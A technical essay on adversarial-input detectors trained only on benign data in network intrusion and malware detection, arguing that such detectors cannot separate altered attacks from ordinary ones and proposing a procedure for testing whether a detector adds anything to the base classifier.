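# Detecting adversarial inputs with only benign training data: why the detector becomes a second attack classifier

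## What the detector must separate, and what data the defender has

An adversarial-input detector is a machine-learning model that recognises inputs altered to fool the model it protects, called the base classifier. The base classifier decides whether an input, such as a file or a stretch of network traffic, is benign or malicious. Attackers can often get past it with small changes that don't make the attack less harmful. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this an evasion attack and the altered input an adversarial example. In security the altered input must also still work. Unlike a photograph with a few changed pixels, a program with a few changed bytes may no longer work.

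Defenders often have plenty of benign data and little else, so they tend to build the detector from that data alone. Whether this can work depends on which kinds of input the detector must distinguish and which of them its training data includes.

### A network intrusion detector and its second model

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) studies a typical case. The base classifier is an intrusion detector for a wireless network of phones, televisions, cameras and smart speakers. It reads traffic in windows of 235 packets. For each packet, it writes the time since the previous packet, the addresses, the ports and the length as a row of 235 bits, then stacks the rows into a square image. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns to rebuild the images of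 benign traffic. It rebuilds unfamiliar traffic badly, so the system raises an alarm when the rebuilding error passes a threshold set at the 95th percentile of the errors on benign training traffic.

The attacker in this study uses PANDA, a framework that Subrat Swain and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker knows the type of model and its input features, collects some benign traffic, and trains a private copy of the detector. They then use the copy to find which timing bits to change so that a malicious window's score falls on the benign side of the threshold. The addresses, ports and packet lengths don't change, so the modified traffic can still carry out a port scan.

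Bunzel and Siwakoti respond by adding a second model as a detector, and describe two ways to connect it to the base classifier. In sequence, the base classifier blocks whatever it classifies as malicious and passes the rest to the detector. In parallel, both models receive all the traffic, and an input counts as benign only if both classify it as benign.

This base classifier learned from benign traffic only, but many others learn from labelled examples of both benign and attack traffic. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that a conventional supervised classifier can identify only the classes it trained on, which leaves it open to zero-day (previously unseen) attacks. The second model has the same job whichever way the base classifier was trained.

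### Four kinds of input

The base classifier $f$ labels an input $x$ malicious ($f(x)=1$) or benign ($f(x)=0$). An adversarial attack adds a change $\delta$ to a malicious input with $f(x)=1$ so that $f(x+\delta)=0$. Whether an input is harmful is independent of whether someone altered it to fool the classifier, so there are four cases.

| Kind of input | Harmful? | Altered to fool the base classifier? | Verdict of the base classifier |
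|---|---|---|---|
| Benign input | No | No | Benign, apart from false alarms |
| Ordinary attack | Yes | No | Malicious, apart from misses |
| Adversarial attack | Yes | Yes | Benign |
| Benign adversarial example | No | Yes | Malicious |

Under this definition, an alteration counts only if it succeeds. Bunzel and Siwakoti found that most of the effect of their alterations disappeared when they saved the altered traffic as an ordinary packet recording and read it back in. A recording stores times in whole microseconds, and its timestamps must run forwards, so saving the traffic changed the chosen timings and the scores returned to nearly their original malicious values. Such a window has been tampered with, but the base classifier scores it almost as it would the unaltered attack.

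The last row of the table gets much less attention than the others. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, took seven tools that disguise malware and adapted them to make harmless Windows programs look malicious. Tools that used to stop once the classifier no longer flagged a file now stopped once it did, and tools that used to insert pieces of benign software now inserted pieces of malware. The classifiers flagged between 16% and 98% of the altered programs as malicious, depending on the tool and the classifier. This attack doesn't infect anyone's computer, but it makes the antivirus product block legitimate software, and its users stop trusting it.

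Adding a second model in sequence doesn't fix this, because the base classifier has already blocked the file. Running the two in parallel doesn't help either, because either model can block an input on its own. The added detector's task is therefore limited to the first three rows. It should flag adversarial attacks, leave benign inputs alone, and respond differently to adversarial attacks than to ordinary ones.

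### Two meanings of "benign"

The word "benign" causes much of the confusion about these detectors. In speech and image recognition, a "benign" (or "clean", or "bona fide") example is one that nobody has manipulated, whatever its class, whereas in security "benign" is one of the two classes.

A speech detector shows why training on benign data alone makes sense under the first meaning. Speaker verification systems check whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker, for instance in telephone banking. An attacker takes a recording of the wrong person and adds a faint perturbation that makes the system accept it. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, built a detector for such recordings using only genuine speech, from 500 speakers in an audiobook corpus and 459 in a corpus of YouTube clips. The basic version learns a sphere that encloses the genuine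 speech as tightly as possible in a space of audio features, and flags any recording outside it. They left attacks out of the training because nobody can list every possible perturbation, and a model trained on known ones tends to overfit to them.

An ordinary attack on the verification system is an impostor speaking in their own, unaltered voice. That recording is genuine speech, the kind the detector trained on, so the detector has no basis for flagging it. Catching the impostor is the verification system's job. The training data include both speech that the verification system accepts and speech that it rejects, and inputs unlike the training data are mostly manipulated.

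Wang and colleagues' finished detector, CODA-OCC, reached an equal error rate of 11.2%. At the threshold where its two error rates match, it flags about 11% of genuine speech and misses about 11% of adversarial speech. That performance is decent, though I would not attribute all of it to the perturbations.

More than 90% of the recordings in the attack dataset had also passed through a loudspeaker and a microphone, while the genuine speech came directly from the two corpora, so the detector may partly be detecting the replay.

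The method is also sensitive to which genuine speech it was trained on. A plain one-class version trained only on audiobooks flagged 8.0% of genuine audiobook speech and 65.7% of genuine YouTube speech. CODA-OCC also used YouTube speech in training, to align the two corpora, and still flagged 19.9% of genuine YouTube speech.

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) reports the same sensitivity with images. A camera runs the first layers of an image classifier and sends the intermediate result to a server, and an attacker alters it on the way. The detector learns from the intermediate results of clean images, collected during an initial period assumed to be free of attacks. Noise on the connection is harmless, but it makes the intermediate results differ from the training data. One such detector had a false-positive rate of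 0.4% over a clean connection and 30.1% over a noisy one.

In security, the training data cover only the harmless side of the decision. *Enhanced Consistency Bi-directional GAN (CBiGAN) for Malware Anomaly Detection* (Wijayasiri, Fok and Thing, 2025) trains a model to reconstruct 3,798 harmless Windows programs and treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of malware. *A Model for Detecting Malware Adversarial Samples Based on Anomaly Detection Technology* (Ma, Ding and Qian, 2022) trains a model to reconstruct 15,840 harmless Windows programs and treats a high reconstruction error as a sign of adversarial malware. The methods are nearly the same, but the first model is a base classifier and the second is meant to be an adversarial-input detector. Neither was trained on ordinary attacks, and the problem arises in this setting. From here on, "benign" means harmless, as it does in security,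 and "unmanipulated" describes an input that nobody has tampered with.

### Why the attack examples are missing

*DOC-NAD* (Sarhan, Kulatilleke and colleagues, 2022) explains why an organisation has few attacks of its own to train on. Firewalls and existing intrusion detectors block most known attacks at the network edge, before anyone can record them in full. Successful break-ins are rare, and when one happens, nobody knows exactly when it began or which logged traffic belonged to it. Zero-day attacks do not exist yet when engineers train the model.

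Some datasets start without any attacks. *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues) uses electric-vehicle charging records that were originally all benign. The "anomalies" in the version it uses are random changes to a fifth of the data.

Adversarial attacks are even harder to obtain, because each one targets a particular model. Defenders can generate their own, as Bunzel and Siwakoti did. But Bunzel and Siwakoti made each adversarial window from a malicious one, so a defender with no ordinary attacks could not use their method.

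The scarcity argument is much stronger for network traffic than for malware. Anyone building a malware detector can download thousands of ordinary attacks. Wijayasiri and colleagues had 10,820 malicious programs from a public repository and only 6,330 benign ones, and Kozák and Jureček list the small number of benign programs as a limitation of their study. The better reason to train a malware detector only on benign programs is that malware keeps changing, so a model trained on old families may miss new ones. Public recordings of network attacks also exist, but many come from laboratory testbeds, including both datasets that Sarhan and colleagues used, and they may not resemble the traffic on a particular company's network.

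### Training on benign data alone

Benign-only training, also called one-class training, goes like this:

1. Collect benign inputs and fit a model that captures what they have in common.
2. Use the model to give any input an anomaly score $s(x)$, which rises as the input becomes less like the training data.
3. Score a set of benign inputs, preferably ones the model did not train on, and pick a threshold $t$ at a high percentile of those scores.
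4. Flag every new input with $s(x) > t$.

Three standard models differ mainly in how they compute the score. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the benign examples and gives higher scores to inputs farther outside it. An autoencoder's score is its reconstruction error, as in the intrusion detector above. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features and gives a high score to an input that is separated from the rest after only a few splits.

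The percentile sets the false alarm rate in advance. At the 95th percentile, 5% of the benign inputs used to set the threshold lie above it, and about the same share of new benign traffic will too, as long as it resembles the old. On a network with a million benign windows a day, that is 50,000 false alarms. Moving to the 99th percentile cuts them to 10,000, but the detector then misses more attacks. Ma and colleagues instead used the average training error as their threshold, which doesn't set the false alarm rate in advance because the share of benign files above an average depends on the shape of the distribution.

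None of these steps uses attack data, so the model can in principle catch a kind of attack nobody has seen, but it depends entirely on the benign sample. If an attack was already under way during collection, the model learns it as normal. The sample may also represent a very mixed class poorly. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) notes that the standard intrusion datasets put email, browsing, streaming and downloads under a single "normal" label, and asks whether attacks could hide in the gaps between them. Traffic also changes over time. According to *IDSForge* (2026), the boundaries that anomaly-based intrusion detectors learn become outdated as traffic changes, which is one cause of their high false-positive rates.

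Results therefore vary a lot. In the earlier work that Sarhan and colleagues review, the best of four methods on one intrusion dataset, a one-class SVM, reached only 61.9% accuracy, while an autoencoder on another dataset reached an F1 score of 96.16%. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, so it is not directly comparable to accuracy, but the gap is wide enough that results from one network are a poor guide to results on another.

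### Measuring the detector

The flag rate is the share of a given kind of input that the detector flags. If it flags 50 of 1,000 benign windows, 90 of 100 ordinary attacks and 85 of 100 adversarial attacks, its flag rates are 5%, 90% and 85%. The flag rate on benign inputs is the false-positive rate. Papers on intrusion detection often give a single "detection rate" for all malicious inputs, which in this example would be 87.5% and would hide the difference between ordinary and adversarial attacks.

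Unlike flag rates, the AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive (an input the detector should flag) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. If three benign inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two adversarial attacks score 3 and 5, the attack scores higher in five of the six benign-attack pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

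An AUC measures how well a score separates two particular kinds of input, so it can change greatly when the negatives change. If the negatives are two ordinary attacks that score 3 and 5, the same as the two adversarial attacks above, the AUC is 0.5, counting ties as half.

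## Why benign data alone cannot tell an adversarial attack from an ordinary one

A detector trained only on benign inputs can learn what benign data looks like, but not how an altered attack differs from an unaltered one. It can therefore only flag inputs that are unlike benign data, and ordinary attacks often are too.

No published experiment seems to test this directly by pairing a benign-only detector with a separately trained base classifier and reporting the detector's flag rates on ordinary and adversarial attacks. The case against such detectors is a derivation, though several published measurements are relevant to parts of it.

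### Anomaly detection as classification against a background

One-class models compute their anomaly scores differently, but they all aim to keep the region where benign data are dense and flag everything outside it. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) makes this precise. It measures the density of the benign distribution $Q$ against a background distribution $\mu$ that the designer picks, much as population density is measured against area. The density $h(x)$ is how many times more likely the input $x$ is under $Q$ than under $\mu$, and $x$ counts as anomalous when $h(x) \le \rho$ for a chosen level $\rho$.

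Now suppose someone draws inputs from a mixture, taking a share $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ from the benign distribution and the rest from the background. With $\rho = 1/4$, that means four benign inputs for every background one. The probability that a given $x$ came from the benign side is

$$P(\text{benign} \mid x) = \frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}.$$

This is above one half exactly when $h(x) > (1-s)/s = \rho$, so the best classifier for separating benign from background inputs draws the same boundary as the anomaly detector. Steinwart and colleagues also proved that a model's classification error approaches the lowest achievable if and only if the region it labels benign approaches the correct one. They used this to build an anomaly detector from an ordinary two-class support vector machine, labelling the real data $+1$ and artificial points drawn from $\mu$ as $-1$.

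A one-class model is therefore a two-class classifier whose second class is an assumed background distribution. This background stands in for the missing attacks and affects the result as much as the data do. Many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly assume that it is uniform. A background that is uniform over packet length is not uniform over the logarithm of packet length, so switching a feature to a log scale can change which inputs are anomalous.

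*Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) examines how assuming uniformly distributed attacks can worsen detection. If benign inputs have density $h_0$ and attacks have density $h_1$, the best test at any given false-positive rate flags inputs where $h_1(x)/h_0(x)$ is high. A benign-only method has no estimate of $h_1$, so it flags inputs where $1/h_0(x)$ is high. The two tests agree if $h_1$ is constant, meaning that attacks are spread evenly over the whole input space. When attacks are far from evenly spread and overlap with benign data, the benign-only method "can perform arbitrarily poorly".

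A method trained only on benign data has no estimate of the density of attacks, which is a problem even for the simpler task of separating attacks from benign inputs. Separating adversarial attacks from ordinary ones requires the ratio of the density of adversarial attacks to the density of ordinary attacks, and a benign-only method has neither. It puts both kinds of attack into a single background class.

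Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) say in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* that detectors trained without attack examples rely on attacked inputs being detectably atypical compared with clean ones. If the clean data contain only benign files, ordinary malware is also atypical.

### The exchange argument

Suppose two worlds have the same benign inputs. In the original world, ordinary attacks follow a distribution $D$ and adversarial attacks follow a distribution $E$. In the swapped world, ordinary attacks follow $E$ and adversarial attacks follow $D$.

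A benign-only method gets the same training data in both worlds, so it produces the same detector with the same threshold. Suppose this detector flags 80% of inputs from $D$ and 95% of inputs from $E$. Its flag rate for adversarial attacks is then 15 percentage points higher than for ordinary ones in the original world and 15 points lower in the swapped world. Similarly, if the AUC for ranking adversarial attacks above ordinary ones is $a$ in one world, it is $1-a$ in the other. No benign-only method can therefore guarantee a higher flag rate for adversarial attacks than for ordinary ones, or an AUC above 0.5 between them.

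Collecting more benign data, using a larger network or choosing the threshold more carefully doesn't help, because the defender would make the same improvement in both worlds. If training involves random choices, the argument applies to averages over those choices.

Benign data alone can't guarantee that a detector will flag adversarial attacks more often than ordinary ones. A particular detector may still do so on a particular network, but a designer who expects this needs a reason from outside the benign data.

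Adversarial attacks are supposed to look benign, so they may lie closer to benign data than ordinary attacks do. If so, the two attack distributions can't trade places as they do in the swapped world, but the detector would do even worse. Its anomaly score rises with distance from benign data, so it would rank adversarial attacks below ordinary ones.

An adversarial attack doesn't have to resemble benign data, because it only has to fool the base classifier. A classifier trained on labelled attacks may pass inputs that look nothing like benign data because they don't look like its known attacks either. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) gives an example with unaltered traffic. XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, was trained on benign traffic and five families of attack, with port scans left out. At a threshold set for 1% false positives,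 it flagged only 10% of port scans. At the same false-positive rate, an isolation forest trained on benign traffic alone flagged 61% of them, so most were unusual compared with benign traffic. An attacker who altered some other attack until it resembled a port scan might also get past the classifier.

### A worked example

Let each input be a single number. Benign inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and ordinary attacks follow $N(6,1)$. The base classifier labels everything above 3 malicious. The attacker alters attacks until they fall between 2.6 and 2.9, where the classifier labels them benign.

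The detector learns only from benign inputs and flags every $x$ with $|x| > 2.58$. This is the density rule with a uniform background, since the density of $N(0,1)$ is below about 0.014 for every flagged $x$.

| Kind of input | Where it lies | Base classifier flags | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign input | $N(0,1)$ | 0.13% | 0.99% |
| Ordinary attack | $N(6,1)$ | 99.87% | 99.97% |
| Adversarial attack | 2.6 to 2.9 | 0% | 100% |

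The detector separates adversarial attacks from benign inputs (the first and last rows) with an AUC above 0.99, but its AUC for adversarial attacks against ordinary ones is below 0.001. The score measures distance from zero, so nearly every ordinary attack scores higher than every adversarial one. An adversarial attack can outrank an ordinary one only when the ordinary one scores below 2.9, and fewer than one in a thousand ordinary attacks do.

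In the swapped world, the ordinary attacks lie between 2.6 and 2.9 and the adversarial ones are centred on 6. The base classifier might have learned to recognise the narrow band of ordinary attacks while passing everything beyond it. The detector's AUC rises above 0.999, even though the detector itself has not changed.

The detector in the original world is still useful because it stops attacks that the base classifier misses. But it does this as a fairly inefficient second attack classifier. Lowering the base classifier's threshold from 3 to 2.58 would catch the same attacks and flag only 0.49% of benign inputs. The detector flags twice as many benign inputs because its uniform background also includes hypothetical attacks below −2.58, where this example has no attacks.

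Detection also depends on where the attacker stops. If the attacker stops between 2.2 and 2.5, the detector flags none of the adversarial attacks but still flags 99.97% of the ordinary ones.

### What would break the symmetry

The exchange argument fails if the defender has something that differs between the two worlds. Examples of ordinary attacks are enough, because they show which distribution ordinary attacks come from. In the example, a defender could fit a second normal distribution around 6 and flag only inputs more than 2.58 away from both centres. This would flag every adversarial attack, along with about 1% of benign inputs and about 1% of ordinary attacks.

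The defender can also use the base classifier's output to tell adversarial attacks from ordinary ones. If the defender counts only inputs that the detector flags and the base classifier labels benign, the flag rate on ordinary attacks drops from 99.97% to 0.1%, and every adversarial attack still counts. The detector hasn't changed. The separation comes from the classifier, which has already labeled nearly all ordinary attacks as attacks.

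Knowing how attackers alter their inputs can also help a detector tell adversarial attacks from ordinary ones. Bunzel and Siwakoti knew that the PANDA attack changes only the timing bits, which fill the first 32 of the 235 columns in each traffic image. One of their two detectors computes the share of the reconstruction error that falls in those columns and flags windows where the share is high. That rule came from the description of the attack, not from the benign data, and they warn that an attacker who alters other fields while keeping the timing normal could evade it.

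Unlabelled data may look like a further option, since any network produces plenty of it. Scott and Blanchard showed that it does fix the problem with the uniform background. If a share $\pi$ of the unlabelled inputs are attacks, their overall density is $h_X = (1-\pi)h_0 + \pi h_1$, and dividing by the benign density gives

$$\frac{h_X(x)}{h_0(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{h_1(x)}{h_0(x)}.$$

The left side increases with $h_1/h_0$, so a classifier trained to tell benign inputs from unlabelled ones also learns the best test for attacks, however the attacks are distributed. The unlabelled inputs must include some attacks for this to work.

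Adding unlabelled traffic to the benign training data makes for a better attack classifier, but it doesn't separate adversarial attacks from ordinary ones. A day of this traffic contains some of each. If every adversarial attack were called ordinary, and every ordinary one adversarial, the recorded traffic would be the same, so the method would learn the same detector.

### Two kinds of base classifier

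How much a benign-only detector can add depends on how the base classifier was trained. If the classifier learned from labelled examples of both classes, its boundary depends on where the known attacks lie, and it may pass inputs well outside the benign region. A benign-only model's boundary depends only on benign data, so it can catch some of what the classifier misses. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses an autoencoder trained only on benign traffic as a second layer of detection, with the stated purpose of catching malicious traffic that got past the first. The autoencoder relabels a sample as malicious when its reconstruction error is above the 95th percentile of the errors on a validation set. A benign-only model can support this "malicious" label better than the "adversarial" label that Ma and colleagues use.

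The problem is worse when the base classifier is also trained only on benign data, as many intrusion detectors are. *IDSForge*, for example, describes a setting where operators can confirm false alarms but have no labelled attacks. Such a classifier passes an input $x$ when its anomaly score $s(x)$ is at or below a threshold $t$, so an adversarial attack is by definition an attack altered until $s(x+\delta) \le t$. A second copy of the same model with the same threshold would therefore flag every ordinary attack that the first one flags, but no adversarial attacks.

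A second one-class model trained on the same benign data tends to miss the same attacks as the first, even if it uses a different method. Both models estimate the region where benign data are dense. If they use the same background and density level, and both methods converge on the correct region as the data grow, the volume on which they disagree shrinks towards zero. The second model catches attacks that evade the first only where the two estimates differ, and better training leaves fewer of those places. A stricter threshold on the second model would catch more, but the defender could instead tighten the first model's threshold, with a similar increase in false alarms.

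Bunzel and Siwakoti's base classifier belongs to this group. Their other detector is also an autoencoder trained on unaltered traffic. It differs from the base classifier in reading only the timing bits, a restriction that again came from knowing the attack. It flagged 98.6% of 1,342 adversarial windows and one of 1,342 "clean" windows.

We cannot tell from those figures whether the detector recognises alteration. The authors tested it on saved recordings, in which the alterations had lost most of their effect, so it may partly have been flagging attacks that the base classifier would have caught anyway. A separate flag rate for ordinary attacks would help decide this, but the paper gives only the combined rate for clean windows.

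### Testing a batch instead of a single input

Some detectors judge a group of inputs together. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) introduced this approach in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy to measure how far a batch of inputs differs from a reference sample, then tested whether chance could explain a gap that large. On handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data, about 50 adversarial inputs were often enough to detect a difference with confidence. The test can't identify which inputs in the batch were altered. To detect individual adversarial inputs, they added an extra output to the classifier and trained it on adversarial examples, so this second method needs more than benign data.

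*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further for images and shows that tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy lose power quickly as batches shrink. One such test flagged 91% of batches of 100 adversarial images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. The paper's own test also compares how widely the images' features spread and how those features respond to added noise. It detected batches of 10 almost every time when the perturbations were moderate in size.

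Their description of the method contains the closest published argument to the one made here. They write that the test checks "distributional equality rather than adversariality", so a harmless change in the data can also set it off. With images, the reference sample includes unmanipulated examples of every class, and harmless change is the main worry. In security, if the reference sample contains only benign inputs, ordinary attacks can also set off the test, because a batch containing them differs from the sample. Grosse and colleagues largely avoided this problem with Android apps because they compared suspicious inputs with the classifier's training data, which included malware.

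The exchange argument applies directly to this test, which compares a batch with a benign reference sample. Swapping the distributions of ordinary and adversarial attacks changes neither the reference sample nor the threshold.

In the worked example, suppose the detector raises an alarm when the average of a batch of 50 inputs is more than 0.36 away from zero, which happens by chance in 1% of purely benign batches. A batch with 45 benign inputs and five ordinary attacks sets off the alarm about 95% of the time. If the five attacks are adversarial, the batch sets it off only about 25% of the time, because adversarial attacks sit closer to the benign average. A batch with no attacks sets it off about 83% of the time if the benign traffic has drifted upwards by half a standard deviation.

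Larger batches increase all of these rates. A consistent test, which finds any difference given enough data, eventually flags all three kinds of batch every time. The defender can remove most ordinary attacks by testing only inputs that the base classifier has passed, but the drift remains.

### How many ordinary attacks a benign-only model flags

In the worked example the detector flags practically every ordinary attack, but measured flag rates are mostly far below 100% and vary enormously from one attack to another. Papers on intrusion detection sometimes promise results close to the example's. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (2025) says that anomaly detectors can catch all attacks, known and zero-day, "equally well". This is partly true, because a model trained on no attacks has not been fitted to familiar ones.

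Much of the evidence comes from CICIDS2017, a public recording of five days of traffic on a test network at the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. Zaro used a corrected version to test an isolation forest and an autoencoder, both trained on benign traffic and set to a 1% false positive rate. Xu and Liu (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, used the original version to test a one-class SVM and local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around an input with the density around its neighbours. These two models flagged about 7% and 17% of benign traffic, respectively.

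| Ordinary attack | Isolation forest (Zaro) | Autoencoder (Zaro) | One-class SVM (Xu and Liu) | Local outlier factor (Xu and Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding from many machines (DDoS) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 63% | 93% |
| Port scan | 61% | 18% | 1% | 53% |
| Password guessing | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% to 1.3% | 67% to 99% |
| Botnet traffic | 1.7% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 47% |

None of these models trained on any attack, so the differences within a column come from where each attack lies relative to benign traffic. The thresholds and the two versions of the data explain only part of the differences between columns, since the one-class SVM had a looser threshold than the isolation forest and still caught far fewer port scans. Each model also treats the space outside the benign data differently, which amounts to assuming a different background.

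On average across six attack families, Zaro's isolation forest flagged 10.5% of attacks and the autoencoder flagged 4.6%, even though their AUCs were 0.88 and 0.90. On DDoS traffic, the autoencoder had an AUC of 0.96 but flagged only 0.6%. An AUC of 0.96 means that an attack outscores 96% of benign flows on average, but at a 1% false-positive rate it has to outscore 99% of them to be flagged. Benign traffic contains many strange flows, and most attacks in this dataset are no stranger than those.

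Xu and Liu are more optimistic, concluding that learning from benign data alone generalises better to new attacks. On three types of attack that none of their models had trained on, the one-class SVM flagged 65%, while a neural network trained on other labelled attacks flagged 17.5%. But the SVM also flagged 882 of 13,261 benign flows, compared with 33 for the neural network, so its higher detection rate is unsurprising. Zaro held every model to the same 1% false-alarm rate and got the opposite result. Four classifiers trained on labelled attacks flagged between 23% and 76% of an unseen attack family on average, all well above the benign-only models. I would give Zaro's comparison more weight because its models had equal false-alarm rates.

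Local outlier factor flagged 5,043 of the 13,261 unseen attacks, or 38%, according to the counts in Xu and Liu's text. The 83.7% printed as its "recall" on those attacks is the share of benign flows it did not flag.

Autoencoders have another weakness, because their reconstruction error does not really measure density. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from any normal data. Suppose that in benign traffic the number of bytes rises in proportion to the number of packets, so that all flows lie close to a straight line. A linear autoencoder that compresses each flow to one number will store its position along the line and rebuild the flow from that. A flood a thousand times larger than any benign flow, but with the same ratio of bytes to packets, also lies on the line, so the autoencoder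 rebuilds it with almost no error and the detector treats it as benign.

Nonlinear autoencoders can do this too. Hashemi and Keller (2020), in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that a network with enough capacity learns to rebuild malicious traffic as well as benign traffic. On CICIDS2017, Kitsune, an intrusion detector made of many small autoencoders, flagged 5.7% of attacks, averaged across attack types, at a 1% false positive rate. To fix this, they hide a random 75% of the features and make the network rebuild the whole input from the rest, which is hard to do for traffic unlike the training data. Their best version scores each input under 100 different random masks and combines some of the lowest errors, so that an unlucky mask doesn't cause a false alarm. It flagged 34.8%, a large improvement that still missed about two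 thirds of ordinary attacks.

The derivation supports the claim that nothing in benign-only training makes a detector flag adversarial attacks more often than ordinary ones. It does not support the stronger claim that the detector flags every attack. A low flag rate on ordinary attacks doesn't show that a detector is specific to adversarial ones, since it may be a weak attack classifier.

Hashemi and Keller's tests under attack come closest to measuring how often one benign-only model flags both ordinary and adversarial attacks. Hashemi and Keller gave the attacker a full copy of the model, let them change packet delays, split packets and inject fake ones, and loosened the threshold to allow 10% false positives. For a version of Kitsune that uses a Gaussian mixture in place of the autoencoders, the average flag rate fell from 43% on ordinary attacks to 17% on adversarial ones. For their own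 model, it fell only from 64% to 62%. Their model is clearly the better attack classifier, but it would be close to useless for telling altered attacks from unaltered ones because it flags both at almost the same rate.

Altering the attacks also lowered the flag rates in Zaro's experiments, to 0.5% for the isolation forest and 2.9% for the autoencoder when the changes were largest. We would expect a fall in both studies, because the attacker was trying to fool the anomaly detector itself. Alterations aimed only at a separate base classifier could move an attack towards benign data or away from it, so the detector's flag rate could fall or rise.

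## How to test whether a detector adds anything to the classifier

A detector is redundant if its flags add little or nothing to what the base classifier already reports. A high detection rate doesn't rule this out, because a good attack classifier also catches many adversarial attacks. To rule it out, the test needs to measure the detector's flag rate on ordinary attacks separately, and to compare the detector with the simplest alternative, making the existing classifier stricter.

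The test should also keep two questions apart: whether the detector responds to alteration, and whether it catches attacks that the classifier misses.

### The procedure

1. Assemble three test sets that neither model has trained on: benign inputs, ordinary attacks and adversarial attacks. Run every altered attack through the base classifier and keep only those that it passes as benign and that still work. If the classifier still flags most of them, a detector that catches them is repeating its work.
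2. Set the detector's threshold on separate benign data and report its three flag rates. If it flags adversarial attacks no more often than ordinary ones, its flags are not a sign of alteration. If it flags them no more often than benign inputs, it adds nothing against them.
3. Compute the AUC with adversarial attacks as the positives and ordinary attacks as the negatives. An AUC near 0.5 means that the score doesn't separate the two. An AUC far below 0.5 means that ordinary attacks score higher, which a defender can exploit only by knowing where ordinary attacks lie.
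4. Discard every input that the classifier flags and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the rest. The detector is redundant if it flags the remaining attacks about as rarely as the remaining benign inputs. If it flags them often but the AUC stays near 0.5, it is a second attack classifier.
5. Run the two models in parallel and measure the false-positive rate of the pair. Then take the detector away and lower the classifier's threshold until the classifier alone has that false-positive rate. The detector is redundant if the stricter classifier catches as many attacks as the pair did.

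The filtering in step 1 can remove a large part of the adversarial set. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, altered attack traffic with eight methods, all aimed at one neural network, and tested it on other intrusion-detection classifiers. Before any defence was added, the altered attacks succeeded 41% of the time on average. The classifiers still caught the other 59%, so counting those as adversarial would credit a detector with catching attacks that the classifiers already catch.

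All three sets should also go through the same recording and processing steps. Otherwise the detector may pick up a difference in format, as may have happened with the replayed recordings in Wang and colleagues' speech test.

Flag rates and AUCs don't depend on how common each kind of input is, so the adversarial set should be much larger than its share of live traffic. If a detector catches 8 of 10 adversarial attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its flag rate runs from 44% to 97%. The AUC in step 4 is especially imprecise because it uses only the ordinary attacks that the classifier missed. With 50 of those and 10 adversarial attacks, the AUC of a score no better than chance has a standard error of 0.1, so an AUC of 0.65 could easily arise by chance. With 500 of each, the standard error falls below 0.02.

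The comparison in step 5 can be unfair because many attack tools stop as soon as the classifier passes the input. This leaves the altered attack just below the threshold, where even a slightly stricter classifier would catch it. For a fair comparison, the tester should make new adversarial attacks against both the stricter classifier and the classifier-detector pair, giving the attacker the same knowledge of each.

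### A worked example with 100,000 inputs

Suppose a network produces 100,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are ordinary attacks and 10 are adversarial.

| Kind of input | Number | Classifier flags | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign input | 98,990 | 495 (0.5%) | 990 (1%) |
| Ordinary attack | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 990 (99%) |
| Adversarial attack | 10 | 0 (0%) | 8 (80%) |

The detector flags about 1,988 inputs. Half of them are attacks of some kind, so it does well as an attack classifier. But only 8 of them, or 0.4%, are adversarial, so an analyst who assumed that every flagged input had been altered would almost always be wrong.

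The detector fails step 2, since it flags 99% of ordinary attacks and 80% of adversarial ones. The tester has to compute the AUC in step 3 from the scores themselves, because these two rates allow a wide range of values. The AUC could be as high as 0.80 if the eight flagged adversarial attacks score above every ordinary attack, or as low as 0.008 if they score below all the flagged ordinary attacks. A high AUC would mean that a different threshold could separate the two kinds of attack even though the current one doesn't.

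For step 4, the classifier passes 98,495 benign inputs, 50 ordinary attacks and all 10 adversarial attacks. We assume for now that the two models' errors are independent, meaning that within each kind of input, the detector is equally likely to err whether the classifier is right or wrong. The detector then flags 985 of the benign inputs, 49 or 50 of the ordinary attacks and 8 of the adversarial attacks. The adversarial share of its flags rises from 0.4% to about 0.8%.

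It can't rise much further, because nearly all the remaining flags are false alarms. Filtering out the attacks the classifier already caught addresses the confusion between ordinary and adversarial attacks, but not the rarity of adversarial attacks.

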